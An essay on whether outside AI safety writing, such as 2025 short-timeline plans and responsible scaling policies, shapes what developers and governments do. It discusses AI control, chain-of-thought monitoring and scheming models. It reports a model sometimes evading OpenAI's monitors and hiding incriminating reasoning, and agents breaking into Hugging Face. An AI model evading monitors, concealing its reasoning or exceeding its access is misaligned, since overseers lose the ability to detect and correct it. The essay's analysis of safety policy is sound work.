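# How much independent AI safety writing changes what developers and governments do

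## The self-fulfilling objection and how influence can be tested

Much of the public thinking about how to handle very capable AI comes from outside the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at small institutes, academics, former company employees and forum regulars publish strategy posts, plans, scenarios and proposals about what developers and governments should do. Independent writing here means such work by people who have no job at a frontier developer or in a government when they publish it.

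Deciding which writing counts as independent takes some care. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a forum post about the plans then in circulation, lists three "independent plans". Two are by Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who both worked outside the big companies. The third is by Sam Bowman, an AI safety manager at Anthropic. If Anthropic follows its own manager's advice, that isn't evidence of outside influence, so Bowman's plan counts as company writing. Work that a former employee writes after leaving counts as independent, but ties to old colleagues and shares in the company may still matter, and a reader should know about them.

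Many of these writers have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do the work of top AI researchers within a few years. Treaties, new regulators and a mature science of AI safety all take years to develop, and powerful systems may arrive first. These writers therefore propose minimal plans that a company could follow with the tools and politics it already has. A minimal plan lists the least a developer should do for safety if it keeps racing and no government steps in. Typical items are guarding a model against theft and monitoring what it does inside the company.

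### The objection

Some readers think that such plans do damage. Their worry, the self-fulfilling objection, runs in three steps:

1. The author of a minimal plan takes reckless development for granted. Developers race, governments stay out, and the only open question is what a company in a hurry will still agree to.
2. Readers absorb this as a fact about the world and forget that it was an assumption.
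3. Pressure for better conduct falls. Safety staff ask for the items on the list when they might have asked for a delay, officials conclude that the experts have accepted the race, and a company that ticks off the list can call itself responsible.

The third step can also happen without anyone becoming complacent. An author who assumes that no government will act has no reason to list work that might get one to act. Readers who use the list as a guide to what matters then neglect that work too.

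The first step is usually easy to confirm, since minimal plans tend to state their assumptions. The second has some anecdotal support. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, written just after its author took a twelve-week course on AI safety, complains about circles that treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) as an axiom. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, describes students who understand the danger and ask why anyone is still building AGI. The teacher finds that the usual answer is that AGI is an arms race. These are only two accounts, both by writers who dislike the assumption they describe, and neither shows that plans led anyone to believe it. People could also pick up the belief by watching the companies compete, without reading any plans.

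Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, comes close to stating the third step outright, although he is criticising the companies' own roadmaps. Developers propose to have slightly superhuman AI do most of the work of aligning its more powerful successors (making them pursue the aims people intend). Dickens thinks this is a bad plan, and he calls the companies' lack of candour about it a self-fulfilling prophecy. No company admits in its roadmap that the risk is unacceptable and that it would rather slow down together with its rivals. Partly because of this silence, the wider world believes there is little to worry about, which makes coordination harder. Safety-minded developers then feel forced into the dangerous plan because nobody is coordinating. He wants every such proposal to open with that admission, and he wants the companies to push for global regulation at the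 same time.

By that standard, an independent author who begins by calling a minimal plan inadequate has done half of what Dickens asks. But the disclaimer may get lost, because a busy reader remembers the checklist and a manager may forward only that part.

Khlaaf and West (2025) make a related objection about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found formal risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary living. He also held that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate the risk, and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to accept.

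Nobody has settled such a number for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that without one, industry labs and organisations focused on "AI safety" have stepped in, using talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risk to justify weaker standards than older safety-critical fields would tolerate. Once armed forces adopt systems under these weaker standards, the standards become normal. They can then spread to policing, energy and border control, because military and civilian engineering borrow standards from each other.

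In Khlaaf and West's argument, as in the objection to minimal plans, a claim about a race leads to looser rules, which then become the baseline. But Khlaaf and West write about language models in targeting and intelligence work, and many of the people they accuse sell the models. They also infer that the rhetoric had an effect from how well it fits the evaluation methods that followed. They leave open what a defence ministry would have done had it never heard the rhetoric, which is the question that matters for the objection to minimal plans.

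### What a self-fulfilling prophecy requires

The phrase comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), which describes an invented bank that is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The withdrawals ruin the bank and make the rumour true. Merton defines the pattern as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false conception come true. In another of his examples, closer to AI, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

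Merton also noticed that the prophet will later cite events as proof of having been right all along. The same problem arises in scoring a minimal plan. Suppose an author assumes in 2025 that developers will cut corners, and by 2026 they have. The author may have forecast well, or the assumption may have helped cause the corner-cutting, as the objection claims, and the outcome alone cannot show which.

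In a footnote, Merton names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes behaviour. Many people who write frightening scenarios about AI hope for this. So a text that assumes recklessness could encourage it or discourage it, and which it does is an empirical question about its readers.

Applied strictly, Merton's definition is too narrow for the AI case because it requires the belief to be false at the start. Most people who write minimal plans would say that the race was already on when they wrote. Biggs's handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) replaces this condition with a counterfactual that is easier to use. In its example, a teacher believes a pupil is gifted, teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well. The belief created the outcome if a low opinion would have led to poor results, but it merely reflected existing talent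 if the pupil would have done well regardless. Biggs adds that the people involved typically think their belief reflected reality when it in fact created the outcome, and that this mistake is reasonable because beliefs often do follow reality.

Biggs also doubts one of Merton's own cases. Merton held that white Americans denied black Americans schooling because they believed them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was largely a rationalization for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would have changed little. A developer that says the race is inevitable may also be rationalizing. If revenue and investors drive its pace, the essay it quotes makes no difference, and the company would have found another if that one had never appeared.

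Biggs reports that in experiments that manipulated teachers' expectations early in the school year, the favoured pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, which put 63% of them above the control group's median. Other studies suggest that such effects fade in later years. The effects can be much larger for particular groups, reaching 1.35 standard deviations among African American students in one body of Michigan data. Biggs also finds scant evidence that bank runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's own parable, the banks that failed already differed from the ones that survived. These findings don't directly concern AI companies, but they show that a mechanism can be real, famous and intuitive while accounting for less than people assume.

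### The reply, and a way to weigh it

Defenders of minimal plans answer that a modest plan is better than none. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), for example, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a rushed company that pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take misaligned AI very seriously, and where about ten employees are really concerned. He thinks this case deserves research and planning because, if timelines are short, there may be no more political will than that. Those ten people would have little time or authority, so they would need to know which cheap measures to ask for first, and a treatise on how a careful civilisation would proceed wouldn't help them.

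A defender could add that one community can both prepare for a race and work for a slowdown. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that preparing for a race makes a slowdown less likely.

A little algebra shows what the two camps disagree about. Let p be the chance that development is reckless, and let d be the amount by which publishing the plan raises that chance. Let R₀ be the risk of catastrophe under reckless development without the plan, R₁ the same risk with the plan, and C the risk under careful development. Without the plan the total risk is

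pR₀ + (1 − p)C

and with it

(p + d)R₁ + (1 − p − d)C.

Subtract the second from the first, and the plan lowers total risk if

p(R₀ − R₁) > d(R₁ − C).

The left side is the good the plan does in worlds that would have been reckless anyway, and the right side is the harm from otherwise careful worlds that the plan makes reckless.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.5, reckless development carries a 30% risk without the plan and 25% with it, and careful development carries a 5% risk. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the right side is 0.20d. The two are equal at d = 0.125, so the plan does net harm only if publishing it raises the probability of reckless development by more than 12.5 percentage points, which would be a large effect for a blog post. If the plan had no effect on anyone's expectations, total risk would fall from 17.5% to 15%.

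The conclusion depends on how much the plan reduces risk and on the starting value of p. If the plan lowers the risk under recklessness by only one point, from 30% to 29%, the break-even value of d drops to about 2 points, and the objection starts to look serious. A plan that nobody can carry out is therefore the dangerous kind, because it does almost nothing to offset even a small shift in expectations. With the original risks, someone who puts p at 0.1 should worry about any d above 2.5 points, but someone who puts it at 0.9 need not worry at all, because the break-even value is 22.5 points and p can rise by only 10 before recklessness is certain. Much of the disagreement over minimal plans may come from different estimates of p.

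The model is crude because it treats development as either reckless or careful, when actual companies are somewhere in between, and ignores any good that the plan's measures do at a careful developer. It also allows d to be negative. A plan whose visible inadequacy alarms its readers would make recklessness less likely, and its measures would still help if a developer were reckless anyway.

Both sides of the inequality depend on readers changing what they do. If nobody acts on the plan, R₁ equals R₀, d is zero, and the plan does neither harm nor good. A critic therefore cannot consistently say that minimal plans are ignored and also that they entrench the race. Anyone who defends the plans by claiming that they guide developers cannot dismiss out of hand the idea that they shape expectations.

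The benefit and the harm may depend on different readers, though. The benefit depends on staff who can carry out the measures, perhaps a few dozen people, while the harm depends on a wider audience of executives, officials, funders and job-seekers, who may know the plan only as a sign of what sensible people now expect. Proof that engineers at a company adopted a monitoring technique from a post would be evidence about R₁ but almost none about d. The harm is also much harder to observe, because lowered expectations aren't documented the way an adopted technique is.

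### Influence and reflection

A text's influence is the difference between what an actor did and what it would have done if the text had not been published. The rival explanation is reflection, in which text and action both follow from the same conditions, such as an incident, a competitor's move or a new model. Suppose an outsider writes in March that developers should test for some danger, and a developer announces such tests in June. The post may have persuaded someone, or a model may have done something alarming in February that both the outsider and the developer noticed. Biggs draws the same distinction between a belief that creates reality and a belief that follows it. A single case can involve both, as when a company would have acted anyway but acts sooner, or differently, because of what it read.

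Four tests help to tell them apart.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. The text has to come before the decision, which is often made months before it is announced. This test can rule out a claim of influence but can hardly establish one. The actor's earlier behaviour also matters. In the Michigan research, the analysts asked whether a teacher's expectations explained later results after allowing for how the pupil was already doing. Companies can be assessed the same way. If a developer was already expanding its security team when a plan called for better security, only a change of pace or direction could count as evidence of influence.

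A trace is a record that links the text to the action, such as a citation, copied wording, or an author whom the drafters consulted. Distinctive links are stronger evidence of influence. Two documents that both recommend "third-party testing" may be unconnected, because the phrase is common in the field. If they share an odd numerical threshold or the same mistake, one probably drew on the other or both drew on a common source.

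Testimony, in which a decision-maker says that a text mattered, is another kind of trace, but it deserves separate treatment because witnesses have motives for what they say. It is most valuable when it is specific, when the speaker loses something by giving it, and when the speaker was present for the decision.

The last test is whether the same thing would have happened anyway, and it is the only one that bears directly on the definition. Comparisons can help, such as checking whether rivals who never engaged with the text did the same thing, whether a law was about to require it, or whether the company had already drafted its own version. Researchers on bank runs had a good comparison because some American states insured deposits in the 1920s and others did not. Biggs cites one estimate that insurance halved the number of bank suspensions due to runs. An unexposed control group is hard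 to find among frontier developers, because there are few of them and they read the same websites.

A developer adopting a safety measure after a post recommended it can be weak evidence that the post mattered, even if the sequence looks persuasive in a retrospective. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 posts each urge a developer to adopt some safety measure, and that 200 of them substantially influence the decision while the other 800 have no effect. The developer adopts the measure within a year in 90% of the first group. It also does so in 60% of the second, because accidents, customers and competitors give it other reasons to. That makes 180 adoptions in the first group and 480 in the second. Seeing an adoption should therefore raise the estimated chance that the post mattered from 20% to only 27% (180 in 660).

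Now suppose the developer's policy also repeats an unusual phrase from the post, and that such copying occurs in 40% of the adoptions where the post mattered and 5% of the others. That leaves 72 cases against 24, and the chance that the post mattered rises to 75%. This result depends heavily on the 5%. Companies sometimes decide first and look for wording afterwards, and if they borrow phrases in 20% of the cases where the post didn't matter, the chance falls to 43%. Copied wording is good evidence that the drafter read the post, but weaker evidence that the post changed the decision.

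### How the record misleads

The evidence that reaches the public comes from people with a stake in it. Authors and their employers report their successes because funders and recruits want to hear about them, and few people publish a list of the proposals that everyone ignored. This selective reporting is more misleading when hundreds of recommendations are in circulation, because almost anything a developer does will match one of them, if only by chance, and whoever wrote it will notice. The 27% in the invented example came from counting every post. Someone who hears only about the matches, and doesn't know how many proposals failed, cannot calculate such a figure.

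Companies both overstate and understate the influence of outside research on their decisions. A developer that credits outside researchers looks open and well advised. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* is about this sort of gesture, a performative show of concern for safety that takes little effort and doesn't change conduct. But a developer may also prefer to present a safeguard as its own idea, or to deny that it acted because of criticism, particularly when it is worried about a lawsuit or a regulator. An acknowledgement in a company document is therefore worth checking against what the company changed, and a company's silence is only weak evidence that outside work had no influence.

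Private advice causes the opposite problem. A writer who sends a draft to a friend at a developer may change a decision before publication, and then the timing test gives the wrong answer. A conversation over dinner leaves nothing to cite. Outsiders with the best access probably rely on such channels the most, and their published posts may be a late and partial version of what they have already argued in person. Whatever they achieve that way is outside influence, but not influence of the text, since the company would have heard the argument without the post. Private advice also makes a missing trace weak evidence against influence. In the example above, an adoption without the telltale phrase lowers the chance that the post mattered only from 20% to 19%.

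## Short-timeline plans of 2025 and what companies did afterwards

Three texts from 2025 are the most direct test of the self-fulfilling objection, because each contains a plan for developers who go on racing. They were written by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Joshua Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If such plans shape what companies do, companies should have adopted some of the proposed measures by the end of 2026, ideally with evidence of where those measures came from.

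### Three plans for a race

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagines a company that tells him it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan, but won't accept more than three months of delay. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready. In January 2025, his median forecast for when an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI developer was 2027. He argued that people with later forecasts should still find that date plausible enough to want a plan for it.

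He thinks at least two things must go right. First, the company must keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from thieves and from the model itself. He sets the minimum at the fourth of five security levels in a report by the think tank RAND, which roughly means withstanding routine attacks by states. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be successfully scheming (working against its developers without their noticing). The company could then use that AI for much of the safety research needed for later models.

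Hobbhahn sorts the measures into two layers. The first, which he treats as indispensable, is to keep the model's reasoning readable, monitor its reasoning and actions, build safeguards that work even if the reasoning can't be trusted, learn how scheming arises, test models thoroughly, and tighten security. The second adds better near-term alignment training, longer-term research such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), openness about the company's safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first.

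He also explicitly assumes that no scientific breakthrough arrives, no major treaty passes, AI systems keep their basic design, and "nobody is willing to stop racing". He compares the result to a plan for a car that covers the brakes but not yet seatbelts or airbags.

Clymer's plan followed later that month. It advises an imagined developer, Magma, that is within a few months of the frontier and cares only about preventing catastrophes on the scale of a takeover by AI or by a group of people. Clymer says Magma should scale up its AI at roughly full speed until AI makes the company's software research about three times faster. Until then, safety work shouldn't slow the company by more than about 5%. He admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that models before that point are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that if Magma slowed down on its own, that wouldn't slow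 anyone else while there is so little political will to coordinate.

But Clymer also puts raising awareness of the risks at the top of Magma's safety work, and he would most like to see a long coordinated pause. If no pause comes and Magma can't automate its research safely, his last resort is for Magma to slow down alone and let others overtake it, partly because that sacrifice would make its warnings more credible.

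*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) orders plans by how much political will they need and adds a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone is trying.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
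| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to raise political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so a text that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan A to Plan E would add about 0.7 percentage points of takeover risk. The side effect that critics allege would therefore matter if it were real. He nevertheless thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes company staff and leaders the people who matter. Plan D is close to the situation in *Ten people on the inside*, where Shlegeris says the need for low-budget safety techniques is an important part of why Redwood studies AI control (safeguards that hold even against a scheming model).

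### The missing government

Akash, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, thought it reasonable to assume that governments wouldn't react in time, but pointed out that a plan based on this assumption leaves out the work that might bring the US government in or help it act well once involved. A plan built around government would include quite different jobs. People would have to show officials what dangerous models can do, and choose and train those who explain misalignment to senior policymakers. They would also have to work out what the trailing companies should do if a rival pulled far ahead, and prepare a proposal for an international project in case politicians suddenly wanted one.

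Akash also doubted that anyone could be sure the government would not act. A new administration was about to take office, AI might cause incidents, and the United States had sometimes become interested in a security problem very quickly, as after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Hobbhahn replied, without defending the assumption, that he would love to see a post laying this out in more detail, and that a similar piece with governance as the main approach might show what to prioritise in that area.

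So he more or less granted that his plan has this gap. To show that the gap drew effort away from government, a critic would need to find people who stopped working on policy because of the post, and none have come forward. The two later plans also give governments a larger role. Clymer lists advocacy for regulation and coordination with rivals among Magma's options, and Greenblatt's Plans A and B depend entirely on governments.

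### Readable reasoning

Current models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read those steps for signs that the model intends something it shouldn't. Hobbhahn asked developers to keep the steps readable even if that made models up to twice as expensive to run in ordinary use, and up to five times as expensive when the stakes are high. He also wanted developers to put less effort into designs that remove the visible reasoning, and to say so as soon as possible if training made the reasoning unreadable.

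OpenAI may not have needed the advice. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2026 that the company had worked to preserve and use chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Those models came out before Hobbhahn wrote, but Pachocki was answering critics, so he had a motive to say this.

OpenAI's most concrete measure is its stated rule that graders don't see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which graders, often other AIs, score a model's attempts at tasks. If they did see it, a model that wrote down a bad intention would lose points, and it might learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down. Hobbhahn had raised the same worry about punishing a model whenever it shows signs of scheming.

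OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule by letting graders see the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences. Greenblatt contributed substantially to that review, and OpenAI staff discussed it with the reviewer.

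Six months after Hobbhahn's post, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) made a similar request. It called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues were among the co-authors, as Gizmodo noted the following year. Mikita Balesni, the second author, had commented on Hobbhahn's draft, but this is weak evidence that the post influenced the paper, since the ideas could have passed from Balesni to Hobbhahn just as easily.

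The similar wording is no better as evidence of influence. In a later study, OpenAI used "monitorability tax" for the extra computing power needed to get the same ability from a smaller, more readable model, and Hobbhahn had earlier written of a "legibility tax". But people in AI safety use "tax" for the drawbacks of almost any precaution, and a commenter on his post uses "alignment tax". OpenAI also found in the study that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to harm monitorability much. It later added monitorability results to its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and released many of its tests so that other developers could publish comparable figures.

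OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. It also says that preserving readable reasoning remains a core goal of its research.

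Part of the dispute that followed was about Astra's design. For part of the network, OpenAI used looping, in which information passes through the same block several times without the model writing anything down in between. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which means the ordinary design needed two to ten times as much. Hobbhahn had asked developers to accept a twofold increase in everyday use and a fivefold increase when the stakes are high. He had partly expected this problem, since he lists as an inconsistency in his own plan that a company unwilling to pause might also be unwilling to spend more on transparent reasoning.

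The savings in those studies weren't measured on Astra, though, and Pachocki says that OpenAI limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supported this forecast, concluding that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, although some architecture changes also contribute. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, worked on that study while at OpenAI. The British government's AI Security Institute saw a similar trend, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

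Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported the decline in monitorability on the day it released the model. The company now measures and publishes far more about readable reasoning than it did in January 2025, but less of its models' reasoning is readable. If outside writing made a difference here, it probably led OpenAI to measure more.

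### Monitoring, security, published plans and staff

Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitoring systems work in practice. He guessed that some companies already used them to catch jailbreaks (attempts by users to bypass a model's safety rules), and he wanted every developer to have a full team building them, giving priority to monitoring AI agents that work inside the company. By October 2026, OpenAI was doing something close to this. It was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

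OpenAI gives its own reasons, however. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that its work on safeguards had become more urgent because of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence of Astra's skill at cyberattacks.

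This big expansion came about eighteen months after Hobbhahn's post and within weeks of the failures. A response to the failures explains the timing much better than the post's influence does. Outside writers may still have supplied ideas that OpenAI's staff had ready when the incidents happened, but there is no evidence of this in those statements.

Security follows the same pattern. Anthropic already had a target not far from Hobbhahn's before he wrote. In *The Checklist* (September 2024), Bowman expected the first roughly human-level systems to need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attackers. If one commenter under Hobbhahn's post read Google's safety framework correctly, Google was further behind, with protection below RAND's third level.

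By September 2026, OpenAI had put its frontier work under stricter isolation and was encrypting checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training. Its overview doesn't give a RAND level, so it doesn't show whether the company meets Hobbhahn's standard. It also doesn't mention one of his more distinctive requests, that a company's security staff should get each new model about three months before the public does. If OpenAI had adopted that interval, it would have been much better evidence of his influence than encryption, which any security consultant would recommend.

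Hobbhahn called the companies' scaling policies a great step but said they lacked detail, and he asked for much fuller plans that outsiders could criticise. Critics around the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their approaches to alignment, after OpenAI published its own in 2022. In April 2025 both companies published something similar. Google DeepMind's long paper sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on technical solutions to the first two. It lists so many core contributors that work on it probably began well before January.

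Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes surrounding each model with half a dozen or so fairly independent checks, because its author doubts that anyone will understand alignment deeply before human-level systems arrive. When a check finds signs of misalignment, the company would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. The author admits that many rounds of retrying may select for a model that merely gets past the checks.

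By the end of 2026, companies also had a legal reason to publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of covered models from California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. Those laws would explain why OpenAI published the document even if no outsider had asked for one.

The request for more resources is the hardest to check. Hobbhahn wanted developers to do about a hundred times as much control research as Redwood was doing, using their best systems. In April 2025, Anthropic was hiring for several alignment teams, two of them new, and said that the thinking behind the essay had already motivated major parts of its safety research. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least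 $200 million a year on average. We can't tell whether alignment's share of spending has grown without a comparable figure for 2024 and figures for what each company spends on making its models more capable.

### Who was following whom

This discussion began before Hobbhahn joined it, and outside Anthropic. Bowman wrote that most of the ideas in his checklist ultimately came from outside the company, though he also drew on many discussions with colleagues. In a long comment on the checklist, Greenblatt argued that its security target was too low. He wanted protection against even the best-resourced states by the time AI made a company's research more than five times as productive. He added that governments might end up using the plans people were writing now, since they would have to ask somebody. Four months later, Hobbhahn cited Bowman's list as insufficient for the stakes, but said he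 didn't think Bowman had meant it as an extensive plan. Hobbhahn thanked Greenblatt, Clymer, Shlegeris and Balesni for comments.

Clymer disclaimed credit for any of the ideas in his plan because so many conversations had gone into it. Even the name Magma is older. Karnofsky (2022) had already used it for an imagined developer in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* The shared name is convincing evidence of influence, but only of one piece of outside writing on another.

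Anthropic's essay thanks Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Karnofsky and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, among others. Its notes cite Bowman's checklist, the scenario *AI 2027* and technical proposals by Greenblatt and Shlegeris. It doesn't mention Hobbhahn or Clymer. This is good evidence that Redwood's people and their technical notes influenced Anthropic's thinking, but there is no such evidence for the two outside plans published a few months earlier.

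This looks like the work of one group of people, some employed by developers and some not, who read each other's drafts and published at different times. Anthropic would probably have written much the same essay without Hobbhahn's post, because the essay's author got the same arguments directly from Greenblatt and Shlegeris. The essay might have looked rather different if Redwood had never existed.

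Apollo's relationship with OpenAI also grew closer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo as one of four outside assessors, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. This is very close to Hobbhahn's second minimum requirement. But Apollo was already known for testing for such behaviour, and OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under an accord with the White House.

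### Whether the race went unchecked

That accord is also the best evidence on whether the plans' main assumption held. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. OpenAI had also paused some of its training during the year, and now says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

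Events in 2026 contradicted the claim that "nobody is willing to stop racing", taken literally, but the details of Hobbhahn's plan fit the year quite well. His imagined company would accept a delay of up to three months, and OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks. He allowed that governments might turn some voluntary commitments into law and require outside audits, and ruled out only major treaties and bigger legislation in the United States and Britain. The accord is voluntary and falls well short of what he ruled out. Akash's comment also proved accurate, because incidents and a hard-to-predict administration brought the government closer.

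No company or official appears to have used any of the three plans to justify racing. There is no example in Anthropic's essay, OpenAI's account of Astra's safety or Kahn's report on the dispute over its design. A systematic search of speeches, testimony and internal documents might still find one.

Anthropic's essay comes closest to supporting the objection. Its author argues that developers can't count on having years to understand alignment before they use early human-level systems, because of the lack of regulation, the competitive industry and the large benefits of AI. The author also thinks that how deeply a company investigates a warning sign should depend partly on whether its rivals are already taking greater risks. Here the race does lower the standard, much as the objection predicts, but the author infers the race from the state of the industry and doesn't cite an outside plan.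 The timing also counts against the objection, because Anthropic's staff were planning around competition before Hobbhahn or Clymer published. Bowman had written in 2024 that, within the limits of Anthropic's safety commitments, staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority for the period.

Citations wouldn't show whether minimal plans had taught the field to settle for less, but the reaction to Astra is weak evidence that they hadn't. If they had, a company that weakened an item near the top of the list would probably have drawn little objection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, if the reports were true. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead the way to an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. Kahn reports that several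 experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which they expected other companies to follow and extend.

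## Responsible scaling policies, from proposal to law to retreat

Hobbhahn thought the companies' scaling policies lacked detail, but those policies can be traced to outside work much more clearly than anything companies did after his plan. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published promise to add safeguards, or originally to pause, when its models reach stated danger levels. The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR.

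METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to decide in advance which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it relies on, how it will catch warning signs, what it will do if its protections become inadequate, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy. "Scaling" here covers any way of making AI more capable, including better tools and training methods. METR hoped that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept such a policy, because development would stop only if the dangerous abilities appeared.

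### One commitment in detail

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and put its own model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

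Anthropic set the danger level for self-copying at a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own.

Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in training methods.) Because a test might come too late, Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold in one test could then have at most about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next.

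If the alarm went off and level 3 security was already in place, training could continue. If that security was not in place, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was real, training would stay paused until the company could store the model so securely that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it and a state would have to spend heavily to do so. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and its executives would consider deleting them.

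### Who thought of it

Anthropic wrote that its policy was in the spirit of a framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration". Its announcement also credited METR with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". METR credits Christiano with much of the content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching the idea with METR in 2023.

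Everyone involved gives the same account, and the acknowledgements were written at the time. But METR's post is dated 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, so the post can't have caused the policy. Whatever influence METR had on Anthropic came through private advice. The post could only have influenced companies and governments that acted later.

The advisers weren't complete outsiders either. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He began advising the company on its policy about a year after the policy came out, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the 2026 rewrite.

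Companies and governments also seem to have been moving in this direction already. Anthropic and other developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic noted that its level 2 measures largely overlapped with them. It named emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as a source alongside METR's framework. It had already tested a model for biological risks. METR's post mentions a British minister and a Californian state senator who were talking about responsible scaling, but METR had been consulting several parties, and the two politicians may have got the phrase from the same people. At the British government's AI summit that autumn, Anthropic also justified the policy by saying that the risks of such a fast-moving technology are hard to measure.

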